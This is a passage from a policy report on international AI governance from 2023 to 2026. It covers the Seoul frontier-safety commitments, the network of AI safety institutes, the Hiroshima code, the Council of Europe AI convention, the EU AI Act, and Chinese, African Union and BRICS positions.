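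The companies kept most of the important decisions for themselves. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. It may change its approach if it publicly explains why. A company could therefore keep its word by setting a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it. But the companies accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which gives outsiders something to check.

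More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The section on compliance covers whether the signatories kept their promises.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The institutes' network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair. Germany and Italy had been potential members because they had signed the Statement of Intent, but the American government instead confirmed Kenya as the final member at that stage, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). China was again absent, although it had been at Bletchley, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety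 Institutes In November* notes.

The U.S. Department of Commerce listed four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways to interpret test results, and including countries at all stages of development. The members also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated sexual images and impersonations used for fraud. South Korea made the largest long-term pledge, $1.8 million a year for four years.

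Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test. They examined the academic knowledge of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, its performance in several languages and its "closed-domain" hallucinations, errors a model makes when it should rely only on the text it is given. The testers found that small differences in method, and in how engineers had optimised the model to run, could affect the results.

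If two institutes can get different scores from the same model, one might conclude that it is below a Seoul danger threshold while the other concludes that it is above. Governments need common testing methods before they can rely on each other's results.

But the exercise showed only that the institutes could work together, not that they would share sensitive information, so it was a weak test of the argument for a small group. Meta had already published the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so the institutes didn't need a company's secrets. They also tested the model for ordinary errors, not for whether it could help with weapons or escape human control.

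*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) recommended choosing urgent subjects on which the institutes could achieve more together than alone. One suggestion was to agree on safety practices, particularly the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. This would have addressed the biggest gap in the commitments, which let each company decide what a good framework looked like.

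### The expert report chaired by Yoshua Bengio

At Bletchley, the governments also backed a scientific report on advanced AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, who later became a co-chair of the UN panel. An interim version appeared in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

For the first full report, Bengio worked with 96 experts. Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. The panel commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say over the content. They reviewed existing research on general-purpose AI without recommending policies, and sorted its risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as disruption to jobs.

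The UN panel draws its authority from the General Assembly, which created it and appointed its 40 members, whereas Bengio's report grew out of a summit and relied on the British government for its secretariat. The panel also has a wider scope. Tanner and colleagues list seven areas in its first report, including human rights, culture and child safety. Bengio's report concentrates on what general-purpose systems can do, what could go wrong and how developers can reduce the danger.

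The narrower project was much faster. Bengio's team published its interim report about six months after Bletchley, while the UN panel published its preliminary report 21 months after states agreed to create a panel. But governments can more easily dismiss a report they had no part in commissioning. The two projects may therefore complement each other, although they draw on much of the same research and have the same chair. Participants in the July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues saw the two reports converging on several risks, including job losses and biological weapons.

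Lawmakers appear to use the summit report. Participants in the same discussion noted that its three groups of risk appear in Chinese AI law. They also discussed SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI whose incident-reporting rules draw partly on the report. A voluntary group can thus influence binding rules, even in a country that has stayed out of much of its work.

### The Hiroshima code and the OECD principles

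The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. Its main product for developers is a voluntary code of 11 actions, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Under the code, developers should test their systems before and after release, report what the systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect model weights, and help users identify AI-generated content. They should also respect privacy and intellectual property, and direct their work towards problems such as climate change and disease.

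The code covers more subjects than the Seoul commitments but is vaguer about when developers should stop. Under the code, developers should not build or release systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights, but they don't have to define in advance which risks count as substantial. The code does list some dangers that seemed remote to many people in 2023, including models that copy themselves or train other models.

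Japan launched the Hiroshima Process Friends Group in May 2024 to win support beyond the G7, and 49 countries and regions joined at the start. According to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, the group adopted a new action plan in Tokyo in March 2026, and civil society organisations can now take part as partners.

Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 also asked the OECD to design a reporting scheme to show whether companies were following the code. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft between July and September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The OECD opened the scheme in February 2025. Organisations answer questions about each of the 11 actions and publish their answers on an OECD website.

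Twenty organisations took part in the first round of reporting. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found a clear difference between large and small participants. Large technology companies had more advanced testing, and developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that triggered extra safeguards. Few organisations had made much progress with watermarks or other technical labels for AI-generated content. Some participants said that writing the report had improved coordination between their technical, legal and executive teams.

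The reports are of limited use for comparing companies. The scheme accepts anyone from frontier developers to small teams that adapt existing models, and participants strongly opposed any ranking, arguing that it would punish honesty and discourage others from joining. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* points out that the OECD lists those that report but does not endorse or certify them. The reports are companies' own accounts of what they do, and they are not independently checked.

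Participation has also grown slowly. CAIDP counted 25 organisations with published reports by 4 May 2026. Later that month the OECD (2026) introduced a simpler version for small and medium-sized companies, and said that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it. That may produce more reports, but the scheme's original purpose was to monitor developers of the most advanced systems. Tanner and colleagues observed that the leaders' texts at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026 did not mention the Hiroshima process.

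The OECD's own AI principles, which date from 2019, are more general. They consist of five principles for everyone who develops or uses AI and five recommendations to governments. The principles concern shared benefits, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability. OECD ministers revised them in May 2024 in response to the spread of general-purpose and generative AI. They added material on misinformation, privacy, intellectual property and the environment, and called for ways to override, repair or safely switch off a system that risks causing undue harm.

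The revised OECD principles had 47 adherents, including the European Union. They create no legal duties, but the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both base their definition of an AI system on the OECD's. Shared definitions make it easier for companies to follow several countries' rules at once and for governments to reach a more demanding agreement later.

### Few members and no penalties

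Critics of these agreements mainly complain that most countries had no part in them (the UN advisory body counted 118 absent states) and that a government or company that breaks its promises faces no legal penalty. Some evidence already supported the second complaint in May 2024. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. By late April, three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

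The governments responded to criticism about membership by saying that they had started small but meant to include others. The leaders in Seoul promised to bring a wide range of participants into their discussions, and the ministers' list included five African and Latin American countries with little frontier AI of their own: Chile, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Rwanda. Scientists from governments outside the network attended its San Francisco meeting. The response is reasonable for technical work, which doesn't need delegations from all 193 UN member states. It is weaker on fairness, because the members still decided whom to invite and what to discuss. It also doesn't address the absence of China, which matters because of the AI systems China can build.

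The British government defended the lack of penalties by telling Computer Weekly that the agreements "speak for themselves" and that the company commitments were a historic first. The texts support a better defence, which is that voluntary commitments let governments and companies try out thresholds, tests and reports before anyone writes them into law. The G7 asked developers to follow the Hiroshima code while governments worked on "more enduring" rules, and the Seoul ministers recognised that they had a role in setting domestic frameworks for frontier models.

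The defence is persuasive when a government goes on to legislate. Otherwise, companies can cite their voluntary promises as a reason not to regulate them, and the promises may weaken when competition increases. International coordination has the same problem, because each government can wait for the others to go first, and nothing in the Seoul texts obliges any of them to take the next step.

### Paris and New Delhi

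France held the next summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. The organisers gave much more attention to investment, jobs, public-interest uses and energy consumption than Britain had at Bletchley. The summit did not deliver the proposals on thresholds for severe risk. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but it contained no such thresholds.

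The United States and Britain declined to endorse the summit's statement, but their objections differed and did not amount to a shared alternative. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. The British government thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the series held in a developing country. It focused on access to AI resources, skills, economic growth and social benefits. More than 80 countries endorsed the final declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. Leading developers also voluntarily committed to sharing aggregated information about how people use AI and to improving testing in more languages. These aims were useful but much less demanding than the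 promise in Seoul to halt development in extreme cases.

| Summit | Main emphasis | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Frontier risks | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
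| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access and development | Signed | Signed | Signed |

All three countries signed the general statements at Bletchley and New Delhi. The Seoul texts, which covered severe risks and how to test for them in the most detail, had fewer signatories, and China was not among them. The summits attracted more countries over time, partly because they moved away from the question of when a developer should stop.

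### New names and missions for the institutes

The institutes also changed. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. That June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The American body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

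ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the US centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference with the findings, while others thought closer contact with the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

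The centre kept some access to models. Tanner and colleagues note that in May 2026 it signed agreements to evaluate systems from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But in June Trump set up a separate voluntary scheme, under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access before release. He put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave the centre's parent institute only a consultative role.

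In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name too, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to a new focus on the science of testing. The ten members stayed, and in July 2026 they met in Seoul and issued guidance on good practice in evaluation. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces the guidance.

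The narrower mission is more practical because governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to run a reliable test, and the first joint exercise showed why they needed to. But it also moves the network further from the decision that tests are supposed to inform, which is whether a model is too dangerous to build or release.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain has since tried to return that decision to national leaders. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global AI agreement, with Britain as an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction, and called for a "Manchester Compact".

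The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for the Compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

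The third is potentially the largest change from Seoul, where companies agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Its effect will depend largely on details that Britain has not yet settled, such as who chooses the experts, what they may see and what happens if they find a problem. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments without their own testing body.

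The G20 is a sensible place to try. It includes the United States, China and several large developing countries, so it avoids the biggest gap in the Seoul group, and it is much smaller than the UN. But its members act by consensus, so any one of them can hold up a text. Burnham wants leaders to sign the Compact at a summit in November 2027, but ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

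The British government plans to seek common international safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks stall, Britain may have neither an international agreement nor a law of its own. A British law passed first would bind only companies under British jurisdiction, but it would give Burnham a working example to show the G20.

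## A binding treaty: the Council of Europe convention on AI

A treaty is harder to abandon than a summit declaration. A state that has ratified a treaty remains bound after an election, so a new government must either keep the duties or formally withdraw. A government can stop honouring a declaration without telling anyone. When the Trump administration gave the American AI safety institute a new name and mission, it broke no legal duty to the institute's foreign partners. A treaty can also oblige a state to provide a way to complain when an AI system wrongly refuses someone a benefit, which a communiqué cannot do.

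The Council of Europe's foreign ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Marcu, 2024) describes the convention as the first treaty to bind states on how AI affects human rights and democracy.

### The negotiators

A Council of Europe committee wrote the text between June 2022 and March 2024, according to a European Commission memorandum on EU Monitor. The Council's 46 member states took part, along with the European Union and eleven non-member states. Seven of the eleven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the other four were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry participated as observers.

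China was not among them. The Council had invited only states that shared its "values and aims", according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Marija Pejčinović Burić, the Secretary General at the time, presented this as a strength. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) quotes her as saying that the world needed a legal standard with support from like-minded states on different continents. This idea of "international" is closer to the G7's than to the UN's.

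### What states must do

The convention creates duties for states, which must then regulate everyone else. The treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) covers AI systems from design to retirement wherever they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with any of these. A company training a dangerous model internally might therefore fall outside the convention, although the voluntary Seoul commitments cover that stage.

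The general duties fall into three groups:

- **Human rights:** States must keep the use of AI consistent with their existing obligations, including those on equality, privacy and human dignity.
- **Democracy and the rule of law:** States must try to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, the courts or people's ability to form opinions freely.
- **Transparency and accountability:** States must require oversight suited to the risk, including ways to identify AI-generated content, and ensure that someone is responsible for harm.

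The convention creates no new human rights. Most articles require states to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the drafters explained that existing laws may be enough. A country with strong rules on discrimination and data protection might change very little.

The provisions on remedies are more specific. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that records exist of how it works and how people use it. Anyone affected must be able to get enough information to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and must be able to complain to an authority. Each state decides what counts as significant or substantial.

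States must also have a process for identifying, preventing and reducing risks throughout a system's life. The process must consider how severe and likely the harm is, include monitoring and documentation, and, where appropriate, require tests before first use and after major changes. Each state must consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it finds incompatible with human rights, but the convention itself does not ban any.

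Supervision is mostly national. Each party must give one or more independent bodies the powers and resources to oversee compliance. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, it must also report to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the states that have joined. The conference can make non-binding recommendations and help settle disputes. The convention has no international court and no penalty for a poor report. A citizen with a complaint must pursue it through national authorities, or under another treaty such as the European Convention on Human Rights.

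### Two ways to cover private companies

Every party must apply the convention in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, each state declares when it signs or ratifies whether it will apply the same principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. According to the explanatory report, these measures need not include new legislation and may be voluntary.

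Norway and the EU have chosen full application, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Switzerland has signed without announcing a choice, but its government is clearly interested in the lighter option. In February 2026 officials and advisers discussed implementing the convention, focusing on voluntary declarations by individual industries, codes of ethics and standards, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026).

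Hiring software shows what the choice means in practice. The drafters named recruitment among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations. Suppose that a Canadian company sells employers in Norway and Ukraine a program that ranks job applicants, and the convention is in force for all three countries.

| Employer | What the convention requires of the state | What a rejected applicant could rely on |
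|---|---|---|
| Private company in Norway | A process to assess, monitor and document the program's risks, with testing where appropriate | Enough information to contest the decision, and a complaint to an authority, if the effect on rights is significant |
| Private company in Ukraine | Appropriate measures against the risks, which may be voluntary | Existing law, plus whatever the chosen measures offer |
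| Government ministry in either country | The same as for a private company in Norway | The same as for a private company in Norway |

The Ukrainian applicant would still have some protection, since a state may not use the lighter option to reduce its other human rights obligations. If the program marked down women, the applicant might win a discrimination case under existing law. But the convention would not guarantee the information needed to discover the bias, though Ukraine could choose to require its disclosure.

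Canada's choice would determine what it had to require of the developer. If Canada took the lighter option, Norway could regulate the Norwegian employer but could not use the convention to make Canada match Norway's rules. Parties must cooperate and exchange relevant information about risks, but the convention does not require them to keep out products from countries with weaker protection.

A state can also amend its declaration at any time. The drafters expected states on the lighter option to develop their approaches as their regulation of companies evolved. But the clause does not prevent a new government from moving from full application to voluntary measures without leaving the treaty. This weakens the argument that legal duties survive elections, at least for private companies.

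### National security and defence

The convention treats security and defence separately. States do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, whether government agencies or private contractors carry them out. These activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

The convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. It applies when police use face recognition to find a burglar, but if an intelligence service uses the same software to follow a suspected foreign spy, the state can treat that use as exempt. States largely decide for themselves where the boundary lies, because no outside body can overrule them.

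The convention does not cover national defence. The drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. As a result, the only binding AI treaty of 2024 does not address the use of AI in conflict decisions, which is the World Economic Forum's leading example.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

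The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, from the EU, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

Fifteen of the signatories are Council members outside the EU, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Five are from outside the organisation: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The remaining signatory is the EU. Its member states have not signed individually, but the EU has declared that the convention will apply across its territory.

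The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 in Chișinău, the capital of Moldova. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council, its ratification counts towards the five the convention needs but not towards the three that must come from member states. Once both thresholds are met, the convention would enter into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed. If the four remaining ratifications came in December 2026, it would enter into force in April 2027.

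Few of the other signatories seem to be in a hurry to ratify. The Swiss government confirmed in February 2025 that it intended to do so, but expected to begin public consultation on the necessary legal changes only by the end of 2026, according to CADE's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The United States signed under President Biden but did not ratify before Trump took office, so the new administration inherited only a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The argument for binding law over voluntary commitments depends on ratification, which came too late here to test that argument.

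Countries that did not help to write the convention cannot join yet. Once it is in force, the Council can invite them, but only with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. Most of the 118 countries that the UN advisory body found missing from the main AI initiatives are in this position.

### Was the weaker text worth it?

The choice on private companies drew criticism before the convention was adopted. The Council's own Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, welcomed the draft but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, took up the complaint in *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* and saw a potentially significant loophole. The objection concerns a large part of the treaty's subject, because private companies develop most advanced AI and make many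 of the decisions about work, credit and housing in which people encounter it.

In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Stoyanova traces the treaty's treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it. The drafters defended their approach by arguing that states with different legal systems needed room to implement the treaty in their own ways. They said they included a clause letting federal countries limit their obligations where power belongs to their regions so that as many states as possible would join. On this view, a flexible treaty that includes the United States and Japan does more good than a strict one confined to Europe.

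The results so far give this defence limited support. Five of the eleven outside negotiators signed, including two of the most important countries in AI, but none had ratified by October 2026, so the concessions have brought signatures without binding duties. A stricter text might have attracted even less commitment, and two years is a short time for a treaty. The flexibility also has limits, since the convention allows no reservations except the one for federal states. A state that ratifies cannot opt out of the provisions on remedies or risk assessment for its own public authorities.

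### The EU AI Act and its reach abroad

The EU's AI Act affects foreign companies whether or not their governments have agreed to it. The Act is a regulation, so it applies directly to companies anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. The Canadian hiring company would have to meet the Act's requirements to sell its program in France, whatever Canada had decided about the convention.

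The Act bans some uses of AI and sets detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, and lighter rules for others. It regulates general-purpose models separately, according to their capabilities. Companies that break the rules face fines, a means of enforcement that the convention lacks.

The EU AI Act's power abroad comes from the size of the European market. A company may find it cheaper to sell one compliant product worldwide than to make two versions, which would also benefit people outside Europe. But it can instead sell a version with fewer safeguards elsewhere, or stay out of Europe. The Act gives foreign governments no say in its rules and does not oblige them to adopt similar ones, whereas the convention offers its parties a seat at a common conference.

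The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its obligations starting in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, approved the changes in June 2026, and they took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new, later dates for the main remaining rules on high-risk systems.

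| Date | Stage of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General application date, which the Omnibus left unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and migration |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

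The rules for stand-alone systems had been due in August 2026, so the delay is sixteen months. ComplexDiscovery (2026) notes that the date for the EU's AI Office to take on its full enforcement role did not change, and the new bans add to the Act.

Supporters of the Omnibus said it would simplify the rules and protect European competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, replies that the changes are mostly cosmetic. Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has gained time without correcting this. Those who think the rules are needed object instead that people will go without the protection for longer. The episode shows that binding law can give way to competitive pressure, although changing it took a public proposal and votes in two institutions.

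The delay also affects the convention, because the EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, supplemented by other EU law where relevant. Until December 2027, if a private employer's software rejects a job applicant in the EU, the applicant will have to rely mainly on older laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

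## Access, development and sovereignty first: China and the Global South

The summit commitments and the Council of Europe's treaty mainly address the harm AI systems might do to people. Many governments in the Global South worried at least as much that their people would be shut out of AI altogether. A ministry without computing power, trained staff or money gains little from an agreement on how to test frontier models. If the rules came first and the resources never followed, the rules could make the existing gap permanent.

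China made an overlapping case, arguing that all states have an equal right to develop AI, that outsiders should not interfere in how each state governs it, that the UN should have the central role, and that technological barriers should come down. Resolution 78/311, China's General Assembly text on capacity-building, combined the two positions. But China is also one of the two leading AI powers, and the barriers that hurt it most are American export controls on advanced chips. Even if the United States lifted those controls, a poor country might still be unable to afford the chips or the electricity to run them.

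### The gap in computing power and investment

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) includes figures on data centres, which house the computers behind most online services. Chatham House, a British think tank, has compared spending, and the UN's scientific panel supplied the figures on supercomputers.

| Measure | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Africa's share of the world's 5,364 larger data centres | 2023 | 1.8% |
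| Share of Africa's demand for data centres that is met | 2024 | About 10% |
| Computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers | 2026 | United States about 75%, China about 15% |
| AI investment in China | 2025 forecast | $98 billion |
| Private AI investment in the United States | Latest figure in Chatham House's comparison | $110 billion |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 2026 estimate | $527 billion |

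Africa's 1.8% of data centres comes to about 97. The African Union puts the continent's share of the world's population at 15% in one place and 18% in another, so Africa's share of data centres is roughly a tenth of its share of people. The count covers buildings, not the specialised chips that AI needs, and the gap in chips is probably wider. All countries outside the United States and China, including rich ones, share the remaining tenth or so of supercomputer capacity.

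The two national investment figures are not directly comparable because the Chinese one is a forecast for AI investment in general, while the American one covers only private money. They therefore don't show that China has nearly caught up. Chatham House concludes that the United States outspends China and that the two together outspend the rest of the world. The estimate for the cloud companies is more than 500 times the upper end of the UN advisory body's range for building capacity worldwide, which is $1 billion a year.

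Whether guardrails would preserve this gap depends on the type of guardrail. If states agreed to require expensive safety tests before anyone could train a very large model, companies in California and Beijing could pay for the tests, but a new company in Lagos probably could not. A complete halt would leave today's leaders with the best models. For the moment, hardly any developer in the Global South is close to the frontier, so rules confined to frontier models would have little direct effect on these countries. Limits on who may buy chips or download models, however, affect even countries that are far behind.

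There is also a bargaining argument for settling assistance before rules. Poor countries have little computing power or money to offer in a negotiation, so their main leverage is their ability to withhold agreement, and they lose it if they accept the rules first.

### China's initiative, declaration and action plan

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. China then sent the text to the UN Secretary-General (Permanent Mission of China to the UN, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The initiative gave China its own position shortly before the summit at Bletchley Park.

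The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, grants all countries "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. The initiative says suppliers of AI should respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to and strictly obey their laws. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development and the disruption of the supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", evidently a reference to American export controls. Developing countries would get open-source technology, shared knowledge and assistance. China also supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

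The Initiative gives safety more attention than its critics sometimes acknowledge. It calls on developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also calls on countries to set up testing based on levels of risk, and on major powers in particular to be prudent about military AI. But it does not specify who would do the testing, what level of risk would be too high or what would happen to a system that failed. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments seven months later promised to answer the last two questions for their own models.

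The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (July 2024) repeats most of these principles and adds detail. On access, it promises cooperation platforms for transferring technology, a fair distribution of AI infrastructure and attention to AI's effects on employment. It also names the UN as the "main channel" for governance.

The Declaration's section on safety is longer than anything in the Initiative, but most of it concerns data protection, hacking, disinformation and criminal use. It calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, under human decision-making and supervision. Countries would write their own laws and set up their own tests "in light of their national conditions", and would share their testing and certification methods. A government could therefore test very little and still comply with the Declaration.

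In September 2024 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, turned to practical help. Wang (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, told a meeting at the UN that China would take ten actions under five headings:

- connecting AI and digital infrastructure
- applying AI in industry, with open-source communities and joint research on models
- training and AI literacy
- data, including resources for more languages
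- safety, mainly by sharing policies and methods for testing, evaluation, certification and regulation

The firmest promise was to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Nearly 40 countries had already attended a first workshop in Shanghai. Wang also proposed a group of friends, an informal coalition of states, to support the work. He did not specify any amount of money or computing power. Workshops can help officials write a strategy or choose a suitable system to buy, but they don't reduce the shortage of data centres.

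Neither the Initiative nor the Declaration contains the phrase "human rights". Both refer instead to privacy and discrimination, and the Initiative also mentions the rights and interests of various groups. Wang warned that judging AI governance solely by one's own values would create division. Human rights is the issue on which China's position is furthest from the American resolution of 2024 and the Council of Europe's treaty. China's position also differs from the one African governments took in July 2024.

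### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's Executive Council adopted the continental strategy in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024. The strategy's five aims are to gain the benefits of AI, reduce its risks, build capabilities, cooperate with others and attract investment. It sets out fifteen areas of action under these aims, from farming and health services to technical standards.

Much of the African Union's account concerns the lack of things that richer countries take for granted. Power cuts are common in most African countries, and data centres may have to run on generators. Few universities have advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Slow connections and rules on where data may be stored make it difficult for researchers to use machines abroad instead. The African Union also observes that a handful of companies now hold most of the data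 on Africans, while African researchers struggle to obtain data from their own public bodies.

The African Union treats AI safety as a concern for Africa as well as for rich countries. Its list of risks includes cyberattacks, fake media that undermine elections, illegal surveillance and online violence against women. The strategy also describes a military danger similar to the one that worried the World Economic Forum, in which an AI system wrongly predicts a conflict, one side raises its readiness and the other responds in kind. It proposes an expert group on peace and security, a centre of excellence on AI safety and an annual safety conference. The African Union Commission would also lead Africa's participation in debates on "existential risks of AI".

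Unlike China, the African Union explicitly ties all this to human rights law. It cites a 2021 resolution in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights asked states to keep AI under human control and make this a human rights principle. A government can therefore put development first without adopting China's view of sovereignty.

The strategy explains why so few African states had joined the earlier initiatives. Most meetings take place in expensive cities in developed countries, African states often hear about them late or not at all, and some discussions are too technical for the delegates available. African experts do attend, but many of them now work outside Africa. Removing these obstacles would cost less than fixing a shortage of data centres, and could start with travel funds and training for diplomats.

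The African Union wants African governments and companies to provide most of the funding for AI in Africa, so that the continent has "sovereign AI capabilities". It admits that private African investment is currently insignificant. Its strategy runs from 2025 to 2030, with a review in 2027, and member states have to carry out most of it. Only six of them had a stand-alone AI strategy when the African Union adopted its own: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal.

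### BRICS, Brazil and India

BRICS, a group of large emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, met in Kazan, Russia, in October 2024. The *Kazan Declaration* (2024) welcomes China's capacity-building resolution and calls for an effective global framework for AI based on broad consensus. The risks it names are malicious use, misinformation, leaks of private information, prejudice and discrimination. The leaders also wanted a global framework for data that would give developing countries a share of the financial and other benefits.

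BRICS supported an "important role" for the UN in AI governance, which is weaker than the "main channel" wording in China's Shanghai Declaration. The members also had different reasons for wanting access. Russia faced sanctions and lacked computing power, according to GIGA (2025), a German research institute that studies world regions. Being excluded by sanctions over a war is very different from being too poor to buy GPUs, as a university in Benin may be. In 2024 President Vladimir Putin announced an AI alliance led by BRICS, and the Russian bank Sberbank was to finance joint research with China.

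Brazil held the G20 presidency that year and had to find language that both Washington and Beijing would accept. In September the G20 (2024) digital economy ministers met in Maceió and discussed AI as a means to sustainable development and lower inequality. In November the G20 leaders issued a broader declaration in Rio de Janeiro, calling for capacity-building and a voice for developing countries, but also for human rights, human oversight and a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. They recognised the UN's role "alongside other existing fora", which left room for the OECD and the summits.

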